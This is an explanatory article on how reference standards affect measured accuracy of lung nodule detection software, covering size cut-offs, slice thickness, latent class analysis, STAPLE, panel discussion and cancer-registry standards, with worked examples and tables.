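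The program found 96.7% of the 151 nodules, and the two readers together found 78.1%. The program had 3.7 false positives per scan when marks on the small nodules were included and 1.9 when they were left out. Sensitivity stayed the same because the small nodules were never among the targets.

Judging by the published figures, the program marked about 740 of the 820 small nodules and the readers marked about 180. These marks would have counted as detections if the small nodules had been targets.

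| Nodules under 50 mm³ | CAD sensitivity | CAD false positives per scan | Double reading sensitivity | Double reading false positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors if marked | 96.7% | 3.7 | 78.1% | 0.5 |
| Ignored | 96.7% | 1.9 | 78.1% | 0.1 |
| Added to the list of targets | About 91% | 1.9 | About 31% | 0.1 |

With the small nodules on the list, the program's lead over the readers would grow from 19 points to about 60. This comparison would be unfair because nodules under 50 mm³ did not lead to follow-up in the trial, so the readers had little reason to record them. A program that marks everything over 3 mm looks much better than a radiologist who follows a clinical protocol if the list includes every nodule over that size, and much worse if it includes only those that require follow-up under the protocol.

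### When a higher cut-off misleads

A size limit based on clinical guidelines can make a test more relevant, but it can also exclude nodules that turn out to be cancer. In Zhao's study, the readers missed one cancerous nodule and the program missed another. Their volumes were 161 and 218 mm³, equal to spheres 6.7 and 7.5 mm in diameter. An 8 mm limit would have excluded both nodules and hidden the misses, while a 6 mm limit would have kept them in the test.

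Software with high sensitivity above a size limit can also miss the largest lesions if it was designed for small round nodules, because large ones more often have irregular shapes or touch the chest wall. AuntMinnieEurope's *Large-nodule lung CAD shows high accuracy* describes a system that van Ginneken's group built for solid nodules over 10 mm. A radiologist would probably notice a large nodule the software missed, but according to the article, such misses would be "devastating" if software read the scans first. The group found only 208 suitable nodules in 890 LIDC scans, so an ordinary test set may contain too few to reveal the problem.

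### Slice thickness

Thick slices make the size of a nodule less certain. A radiologist has to decide whether a faint patch on the slice above or below belongs to the nodule or is only a blend of its edge with the surrounding air. In an early training session for Meyer's experiment, the researchers told radiologists to include every point that the nodule affected. Some felt pressured to include patches they were certain lay outside it, and the final instructions left the decision to the radiologists.

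A wrong decision about whether to include a slice causes a larger volume error when slices are thicker. If a reader adds one extra slice to a 6 mm nodule and draws a 3 mm circle on it, the measured volume increases by 7 mm³ (6%) with 1 mm slices and by 18 mm³ (16%) with 2.5 mm slices. Reeves and colleagues found that 66 of their 518 nodules were too small for reliable measurement at their slice thickness, according to a widely used standard for measuring tumours. Most of these were on slices of 2.5 or 3 mm. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* recommends slices of 1.5 mm or less.

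Thick slices also hide small nodules from the panel, which raises the effective size limit regardless of the instructions. In *Incorporation of CAD (computer-aided detection) with thin-slice lung CT*, readers found 121 nodules on low-dose scans with 5 mm slices and 283 on diagnostic scans with 1 mm slices. Suppose the 121 were all among the 283 and formed the reference list. Software that found all 283 on the thin slices would have perfect sensitivity but 162 false positives. If the 283 formed the list instead, software that found all 121 on the thick slices would have a sensitivity of 43%. A higher size limit would probably narrow this gap, because most of the nodules missed on thick slices are likely to be small.

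## Reference standards that do not rest on one vote

Changing the size limit or the number of votes required alters the list of nodules, but each lesion is still either on the list or off it, and every reader's vote counts equally. Researchers have tried several alternatives.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class analysis | Which readers marked each candidate lesion | An estimated accuracy for each reader and a probability that each candidate is a nodule | Readers make their errors independently |
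| STAPLE | Each reader's outlines | An estimated accuracy for each reader and a probability that each point belongs to the nodule | The same, for points in the image |
| Discussion | Separate readings and the readers' comments | One agreed list | Discussion corrects more errors than it introduces |
| Scoring by agreement level | The number of votes for each nodule | A separate score for each level | A vote means the same thing on every scan |
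| Scoring against other readers | Each reader's own list | The software's score beside the radiologists' scores | Radiologists are a suitable yardstick |
| Cancer diagnosis | Pathology, registries and later scans | A list of cancers | Researchers can trace each diagnosis to the right spot on the scan |

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis treats the true status of each candidate lesion as unknown ("latent"). It assumes that each candidate is either a nodule or a look-alike, and that readers mark the two at different rates. It then finds the rates that best fit the readers' marks.

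Let π be the share of candidates that are nodules, *s*ⱼ the probability that reader *j* marks a nodule, and *f*ⱼ the probability that the same reader marks a look-alike. For candidate *i*, let *a*ᵢⱼ equal *s*ⱼ if the reader marked it and 1 − *s*ⱼ if not. Let *b*ᵢⱼ equal *f*ⱼ if the reader marked it and 1 − *f*ⱼ if not. If the readers err independently, the likelihood of all their marks is:

*L* = ∏ᵢ [π ∏ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ + (1 − π) ∏ⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ]

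A computer searches for the values of π, *s* and *f* that make *L* as large as possible. The method needs at least three readers, because two readers produce only three independent proportions, too few to estimate five unknowns, while three readers produce seven for seven unknowns.

The probability that a candidate is a nodule is the first term in the brackets divided by the whole bracket. Suppose a third of the candidates are nodules and readers A, B and C each mark 70% of them. Suppose also that A marks 1% of look-alikes, B marks 20% and C marks 5%. A candidate that only A marked then has an 81% chance of being a nodule, while one that only B marked has a 14% chance, although a vote count would treat them alike.

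The candidates should include some places that nobody marked, or the formula needs a correction for leaving them out. A lung has no natural number of such places, so the researchers have to choose them, as with kappa.

*Assessing Operating Characteristics of CAD Algorithms* (Roy Choudhury, Yi and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to 36 LIDC scans with 1,145 candidates. Four radiologists had read the scans without CAD, and four others had read them with it. The model assigned the same accuracy to all four readers in a group. Estimated sensitivity was 55% without CAD and 68% with it. The CAD group's sensitivity was 83% when measured instead against a panel standard based on agreement among at least three of the unaided readers.

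The later full paper also tested both approaches on simulated marks, whose true answers were known. Measuring against a panel underestimated sensitivity by an average of 23% to 27%, while the latent class estimate was 2% to 6% too low.

These two results point in opposite directions, because the panel gave a lower figure than latent class analysis should have in one case and a much higher one in the other. The simulations assumed independent errors. If a share *w* of the panel's list consists of real nodules and the rest are look-alikes, another reader's measured sensitivity is then:

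*ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*

This cannot exceed the true sensitivity *s*, because readers mark look-alikes less often than nodules. But on the LIDC scans, the panel figure was 15 points above the latent class estimate, so the errors there were probably not independent. One likely reason is that some nodules are easy for everyone. Another is that the CAD group could see the first group's marks as well as the software's, which also makes it hard to credit the software with the whole rise from 55% to 68%.

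### What shared errors do to the estimate

To see how large the problem can be, suppose three readers examine 50 easy nodules, 50 hard nodules and 200 look-alikes. As in the earlier examples, each reader marks an easy nodule with probability 0.95, a hard one with probability 0.45 and a look-alike with probability 0.05. Fitting the two-class model to the expected numbers of marks gives the middle row of this table.

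| | Nodules among the 300 candidates | A similar reader's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 70% |
| Latent class analysis | 72 | 87% |
| Two-of-three vote | 72 | 79% |

The model classifies many of the hard nodules as look-alikes, because both get few marks. This makes readers appear much better than they are. In this example, the latent class estimate is even further from the truth than the vote. The researchers could not detect the error from the data, because the model exactly reproduces the expected number of lesions with zero, one, two and three marks.

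*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and shows that the estimates depend entirely on how often the tests agree. When errors are not independent, the estimates "clearly have no basis". A model with more readers can include a third class for lesions that about half of the readers mark, but the statistics do not show whether these lesions are nodules that are difficult to identify or scars that look like nodules.

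To see how such errors affect real readers, researchers need diagnoses that do not come from a panel. In *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) used 100 chest X-rays with such diagnoses. Fifty showed cancers that pathologists had confirmed, and 50 came from people with normal CT scans. Ten radiologists marked possible cancers, and the researchers built five reference standards from their readings. They then used each standard to score ten other radiologists and a commercial detection program.

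| Reference standard | Cancers it included | Radiologists' sensitivity | Program's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 100% | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Latent class analysis | 72.6% | 83.2% | 97.4% |
| Majority of seven | 68.8% | 83.8% | 94.6% |
| Most experienced reader | 70.2% | 77.3% | 87.0% |
| Two readers after discussion | 62.2% | 84.6% | 97.5% |
| Three readers after discussion | 60.4% | 84.8% | 94.1% |

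Latent class analysis came closest to the pathology results overall, and it labelled no normal X-ray as cancer. But it overstated the radiologists' sensitivity by about 17 points, because the readers who built the standard tended to miss the same cancers as the readers being scored. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-rays.

Using the most experienced reader's list as the reference standard gave the most accurate sensitivities because two errors partly cancelled out. The cancers missing from the list raised other readers' measured sensitivity. But that reader also called about 6% of the normal X-rays abnormal, which lowered the measured sensitivity of readers who correctly left them unmarked.

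CT shows nodules far better than a chest X-ray does, so readers should miss the same nodule less often. This still happens, as the reviews of LUNA16's false positives showed, and latent class analysis cannot recover a nodule that no reader marked.

### STAPLE

STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation) applies a similar model to outlines. It works on voxels, the small blocks that make up a CT image, rather than whole lesions. It starts with a guess at each reader's accuracy and uses it to calculate the probability that each voxel belongs to the nodule. It then re-estimates the readers' accuracy from those probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Readers whose outlines fit the emerging consensus get more weight.

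*An analysis of early studies released by the Lung Imaging Database Consortium* (Ross, Miller and colleagues, 2007) ran STAPLE separately on each nodule in 41 LIDC scans. The readers' average sensitivities ranged from 0.77 to 0.91 for nodules that all four readers had accepted, and from 0.37 to 0.74 for disputed nodules.

These figures describe how much of a nodule's volume a reader outlined, so they are not comparable with detection sensitivities reported elsewhere. Much of the fall may also be automatic, because if STAPLE treats a disputed lesion as real, a reader who did not outline it gets a sensitivity of about zero for it, however well they outline nodules. The LIDC files do not list readers in a consistent order, so "reader four", who had the lowest average in both groups, may be several people.

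Ross and colleagues would have preferred to know each reader's accuracy in advance, which would help most with disputed lesions. When two readers outline a lesion and two leave it blank, a calculation that uses only that lesion includes no outside evidence of which readers are more accurate. Most of the voxel probabilities were still below 0.25 or above 0.75. Such probabilities can look decisive even when the readers disagree about whether there is a nodule.

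### Discussing the disputed cases

Panels can also discuss their disagreements before anyone settles the list. The LIDC avoided meetings partly because one strong personality can sway them, but readers can instead discuss cases anonymously and in writing. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested this on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two panels of three radiologists read each image, then exchanged comments online within their own panel. The researchers compared the panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement.

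| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Two "any reader" votes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Discussion helped with fractures, which readers mostly disagreed about because some had overlooked them. Once a colleague pointed out a fracture, the others usually accepted it. With nodules, readers also disagreed about whether a faint spot was real and what it was, and discussion brought the two panels no closer to agreement than a simple majority vote had. Readers ended up labeling many of the disputed nodules "hedge", an answer they could give instead of "present" or "absent".

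The same difference probably applies to CT, although nodules on X-rays are harder to judge. Two panels can each reach a consensus and still list different nodules.

### Scoring at every agreement level

Organisers can also keep each radiologist's vote and report a result for each level of agreement. The LNDb competition reported results for nodules with at least one vote and for those with at least two. A developer could therefore see how much of a low score came from nodules that only one radiologist had accepted.

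Counting votes works best if every scan has the same number of readers, which was not true of LNDb. Suppose each radiologist has a 50% chance of marking a nodule. With one reader, the nodule has a 50% chance of joining the list and cannot get two votes. With three readers, it has an 88% chance of joining the list and a 50% chance of getting at least two votes. Whether a nodule gets at least two votes therefore depends partly on how many radiologists read the scan.

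Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, turned the comparison around. They fixed the share of nodules that the software may miss and measured how many false positives it needed to meet that target at each agreement level. To set the threshold, they ran the detector on *n* calibration scans and calculated *R*, the average share of nodules missed per scan. They then chose the highest threshold that satisfied:

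(*nR* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the largest acceptable miss rate. With 100 calibration scans and an α of 10%, *R* can be at most 9.1%. This small margin makes it possible to guarantee that the expected miss rate on a new scan is at most α, provided that the new scan resembles the calibration scans.

For LIDC nodules with at least three votes, the detector reached a sensitivity of 91.35% at 2.25 false positives per scan. It had to make more marks to find nodules with fewer votes, and Hulsman and colleagues concluded that it could not find one-vote nodules efficiently. The guarantee therefore applies only to the voting rule used to set the threshold. A hospital cannot rely on a threshold set with the three-vote list if its radiologists follow up nodules that most LIDC readers would have rejected.

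Hulsman and colleagues also average sensitivity over scans, whereas an FROC curve pools all the nodules. If software finds nine of ten nodules on one scan and one of two on another, its pooled sensitivity is 10/12, or 83%, but the average of the two scans' sensitivities is 70%. Averaging over scans gives patients with few nodules as much weight as those with many.

### Radiologists as the yardstick

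A sensitivity of 91% is hard to interpret without a radiologist's score on the same list of nodules. Hulsman and colleagues compare their 91% with the scores in Armato's *Assessment of radiologist performance*, which tested radiologists against panels of their colleagues. The comparison is rough because those radiologists read different scans and were scored against smaller panels.

Researchers get a fairer comparison by using each reader's list as the reference in turn. They score the software and the remaining readers against that list, then average the results. The next table shows these averages for the 100 nodules and 200 look-alikes above. Systems X and Y are from the earlier example, where X is better at easy nodules and Y at hard ones.

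| Scored against one reader's list | Sensitivity | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Another reader | 70% | 24 |
| System X | 63% | 8 |
| System Y | 64% | 16 |
| A perfect detector | 88% | 30 |

Another radiologist scores only 70% and makes more false positives than Y, so Y's 64% is better than it might look to a developer who saw that figure alone. But comparison with radiologists shows whether software behaves like one, not whether it is right, so the perfect detector has the most "false positives", as the perfect reader did under the stricter voting rules.

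Hendrix and colleagues used a version of this method in their test on 100 scans from each of two Dutch hospitals. Five thoracic radiologists with between 2 and 21 years of experience worked separately, and a benign nodule needed three votes to count. To score one radiologist, they rebuilt the list of benign nodules from the other four readers' marks, so that the radiologist's own vote could not raise their score. They rescored the software against each new list at 1.0 false positive per scan.

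On average, the software was more sensitive than the radiologists by 14 percentage points for benign nodules that needed follow-up and 17 points for metastases (cancers that had spread to the lung), but it made 0.6 more false positives per scan. The comparison with Radiologist 2, who made only 0.1 false positives per scan, shows how much this difference matters. The figures below are for the second hospital, and the last row comes from the software's FROC curve for the full panel's list.

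| | False positives per scan | Benign nodules needing follow-up | Metastases | Primary lung cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 2 | 0.1 | 70% | 66% | 91% |
| Software, as compared in the study | 1.0 | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Software at a stricter threshold | 0.125 | 72% | 76% | 88% |

At nearly the same false positive rate, the software's lead over the radiologist falls from 25 percentage points to about two for benign nodules and from 26 to 10 for metastases. The radiologist does slightly better on primary cancers, but there are 32 of these, so each one accounts for about three points.

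### Cancer diagnoses as the standard

Hendrix and colleagues included cancers in the reference standard regardless of how many votes they received from the panel. At each hospital, they chose 25 patients with stage I lung cancer, 25 with metastases, 25 with larger benign nodules, and 25 with small benign nodules or no nodules. Two radiologists outside the panel matched the marked lesions to diagnoses in the Netherlands Cancer Registry, using the recorded lobe, size and tissue type along with the patient's other scans. They also searched for cancers that the panel had missed.

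This design helps to answer a question that LUNA16's data cannot: how many cancers would a three-vote rule leave out?

| | Cancers on the list | Not found by a majority | Software's sensitivity on all of them | Software's sensitivity if each needed three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary cancers, first hospital | 27 | 0 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Primary cancers, second hospital | 32 | 0 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
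| Metastases, first hospital | 165 | 55 | 90.3% | 98.2% |
| Metastases, second hospital | 113 | 27 | 92.0% | 96.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the published counts if the software ran at the same threshold throughout. A strict vote would have excluded 82 of the 278 metastases (29%) but no primary cancers. It would also have left most of the software's misses uncounted. At the first hospital, the software missed 16 metastases, and most of the panel had also missed 14 of them.

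The result for primary cancers is reassuring but limited. Their median diameter at the second hospital was 18 mm, compared with 7 mm for metastases, and large cancers are hard to overlook. Screening is meant to find them when they are smaller. The researchers also excluded three registered cancers that they could not locate on the scans, each of which would have counted as a miss for both readers and software.

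The metastasis labels are also somewhat uncertain. The registry accepts diagnoses from imaging as well as biopsy, so a patient with several metastases may have had only one biopsied, or none. The two radiologists then had to judge which spots were metastases.

A diagnosis shows which lesions mattered to the patient, but not whether a benign spot is a nodule. A small scar and a small benign nodule can both stay unchanged for years without a cancer diagnosis. Of the 1,617 findings that the panel annotated, 622 made the final list and 375 fell outside the size limits. The other 620 were not cancer and lacked a majority, so they went on the exclusion list, as in LUNA16, because the cancer registry could not show whether they were nodules.

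False positives still depended on the panel. One radiologist reviewed 50 of the software's false positives, and the researchers considered 27 to be possible nodules that the panel had overlooked or misjudged. The "benign" label is also provisional, because Hendrix and colleagues required a lesion to be stable with no cancer diagnosis for two years, and a slow-growing cancer in a faint nodule can meet that test.

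A method's measured benefit can depend on whether a study counts nodules or cancers. Health Imaging's *Two heads not better than one* describes a screening study in which a second reader raised the number of nodules found by 19% but the number of people found to have cancer by only 2.7%. The reference for cancer was a review of earlier scans from people diagnosed within two years. Ridley's *CAD detects more lung nodules but not necessarily more cancer* reports that software significantly improved radiologists' detection of nodules but not of cancers. Cancers are much rarer than nodules, so a study can easily be too small to detect a real improvement in finding them. Still, a large increase in nodules found is weak evidence of a large increase in cancers found.

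Some researchers test software only on cancers that radiologists missed. In a 2016 study of 50 lung cancers from an international screening project, reported by AuntMinnie, four CAD systems found between 56% and 70% of the lesions missed on earlier scans. They missed about a fifth of the cancers on the later scans where radiologists had found them. The original readers' sensitivity on a set of missed cancers is zero by design, so this kind of test can show that software can find cancers that radiologists miss, but not that it is better than a radiologist.

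The training data can still come from a panel. Developers trained the program in *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening* on 1,805 LIDC-IDRI nodules from 888 scans, then tested it on cancers from the National Lung Screening Trial. LUNA16 took 1,186 nodules from the same number of scans.

### How newer datasets set their labels

Recent public datasets have more screening scans than LIDC-IDRI but fewer independent opinions on each. Topalis and colleagues compare several of them with their own dataset, LUCQUE, in a table that also includes the labels Tushar and colleagues made for *Reproducible Benchmarking for Lung Nodule Detection and Malignancy Classification*, a benchmark revised in 2026.

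| Dataset | Size | How researchers set the labels | Several independent readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI (2011) | 1,018 scans | Radiologists outlined nodules by hand | Yes, four |
| Duke Lung Cancer Screening (2025) | 1,613 public scans | Semi-automatic boxes around nodules | No |
| LUCQUE (2026) | 1,678 scans | One radiologist outlined nodules by hand | No |
| Tushar and colleagues' labels for the National Lung Screening Trial | More than 900 people with cancer | Semi-automatic 3D boxes | Not applicable to the cancer diagnosis |

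The effect of semi-automatic labelling depends on which step the software performs. If a person locates the nodule and software only draws the box, the main risk is an error in size or position, which can change whether a mark counts as a hit. If software proposes the locations, the person checking them may never see the nodules it misses. Detectors that resemble that software would then score too well. The same would happen with a reference list extended with one system's false positives.

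Tushar and colleagues' boxes come from people diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of the scan, so the choice of patients does not depend on a vote about what counts as a nodule. As with any cancer-based list, benign nodules are left out, so a detector that marks one has not necessarily made a mistake. The boxes are therefore better for measuring sensitivity for cancer than for counting false positives.

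LUCQUE's radiologist saw only the scans, not the patients' histories or screening results, so the labels are independent of the original reading. But because one radiologist labeled the whole dataset, that person's habits affect all the labels. The same radiologist also marked a noticeably different set of nodules on a second reading.

The dataset also records the Lung-RADS category that a hospital radiologist gave each scan, which allows an indirect check on those habits. The annotator found no nodules or cysts on 872 scans, but only 134 scans in the whole dataset had category 0 (incomplete) or category 1 (no nodules, or only clearly benign ones). At least 738 of those 872 scans therefore had a category that normally implies a nodule or another finding worth recording. Many of those findings may have been under 3 mm, since the smallest nodule the annotator outlined was just above that size.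 Even so, a list based on the hospital readings could have been very different.

LUCQUE has one reader per scan, so users cannot score software by how many readers agreed or estimate the reader's accuracy from the marks. Developers send their software to LUCQUE's platform and never receive the scans, so they cannot train on the scans used to test it. Topalis and colleagues plan to add follow-up scans, diagnostic results and annotations by several experts, which would let users compare the experts' vote with the outcome on the same screening scans.
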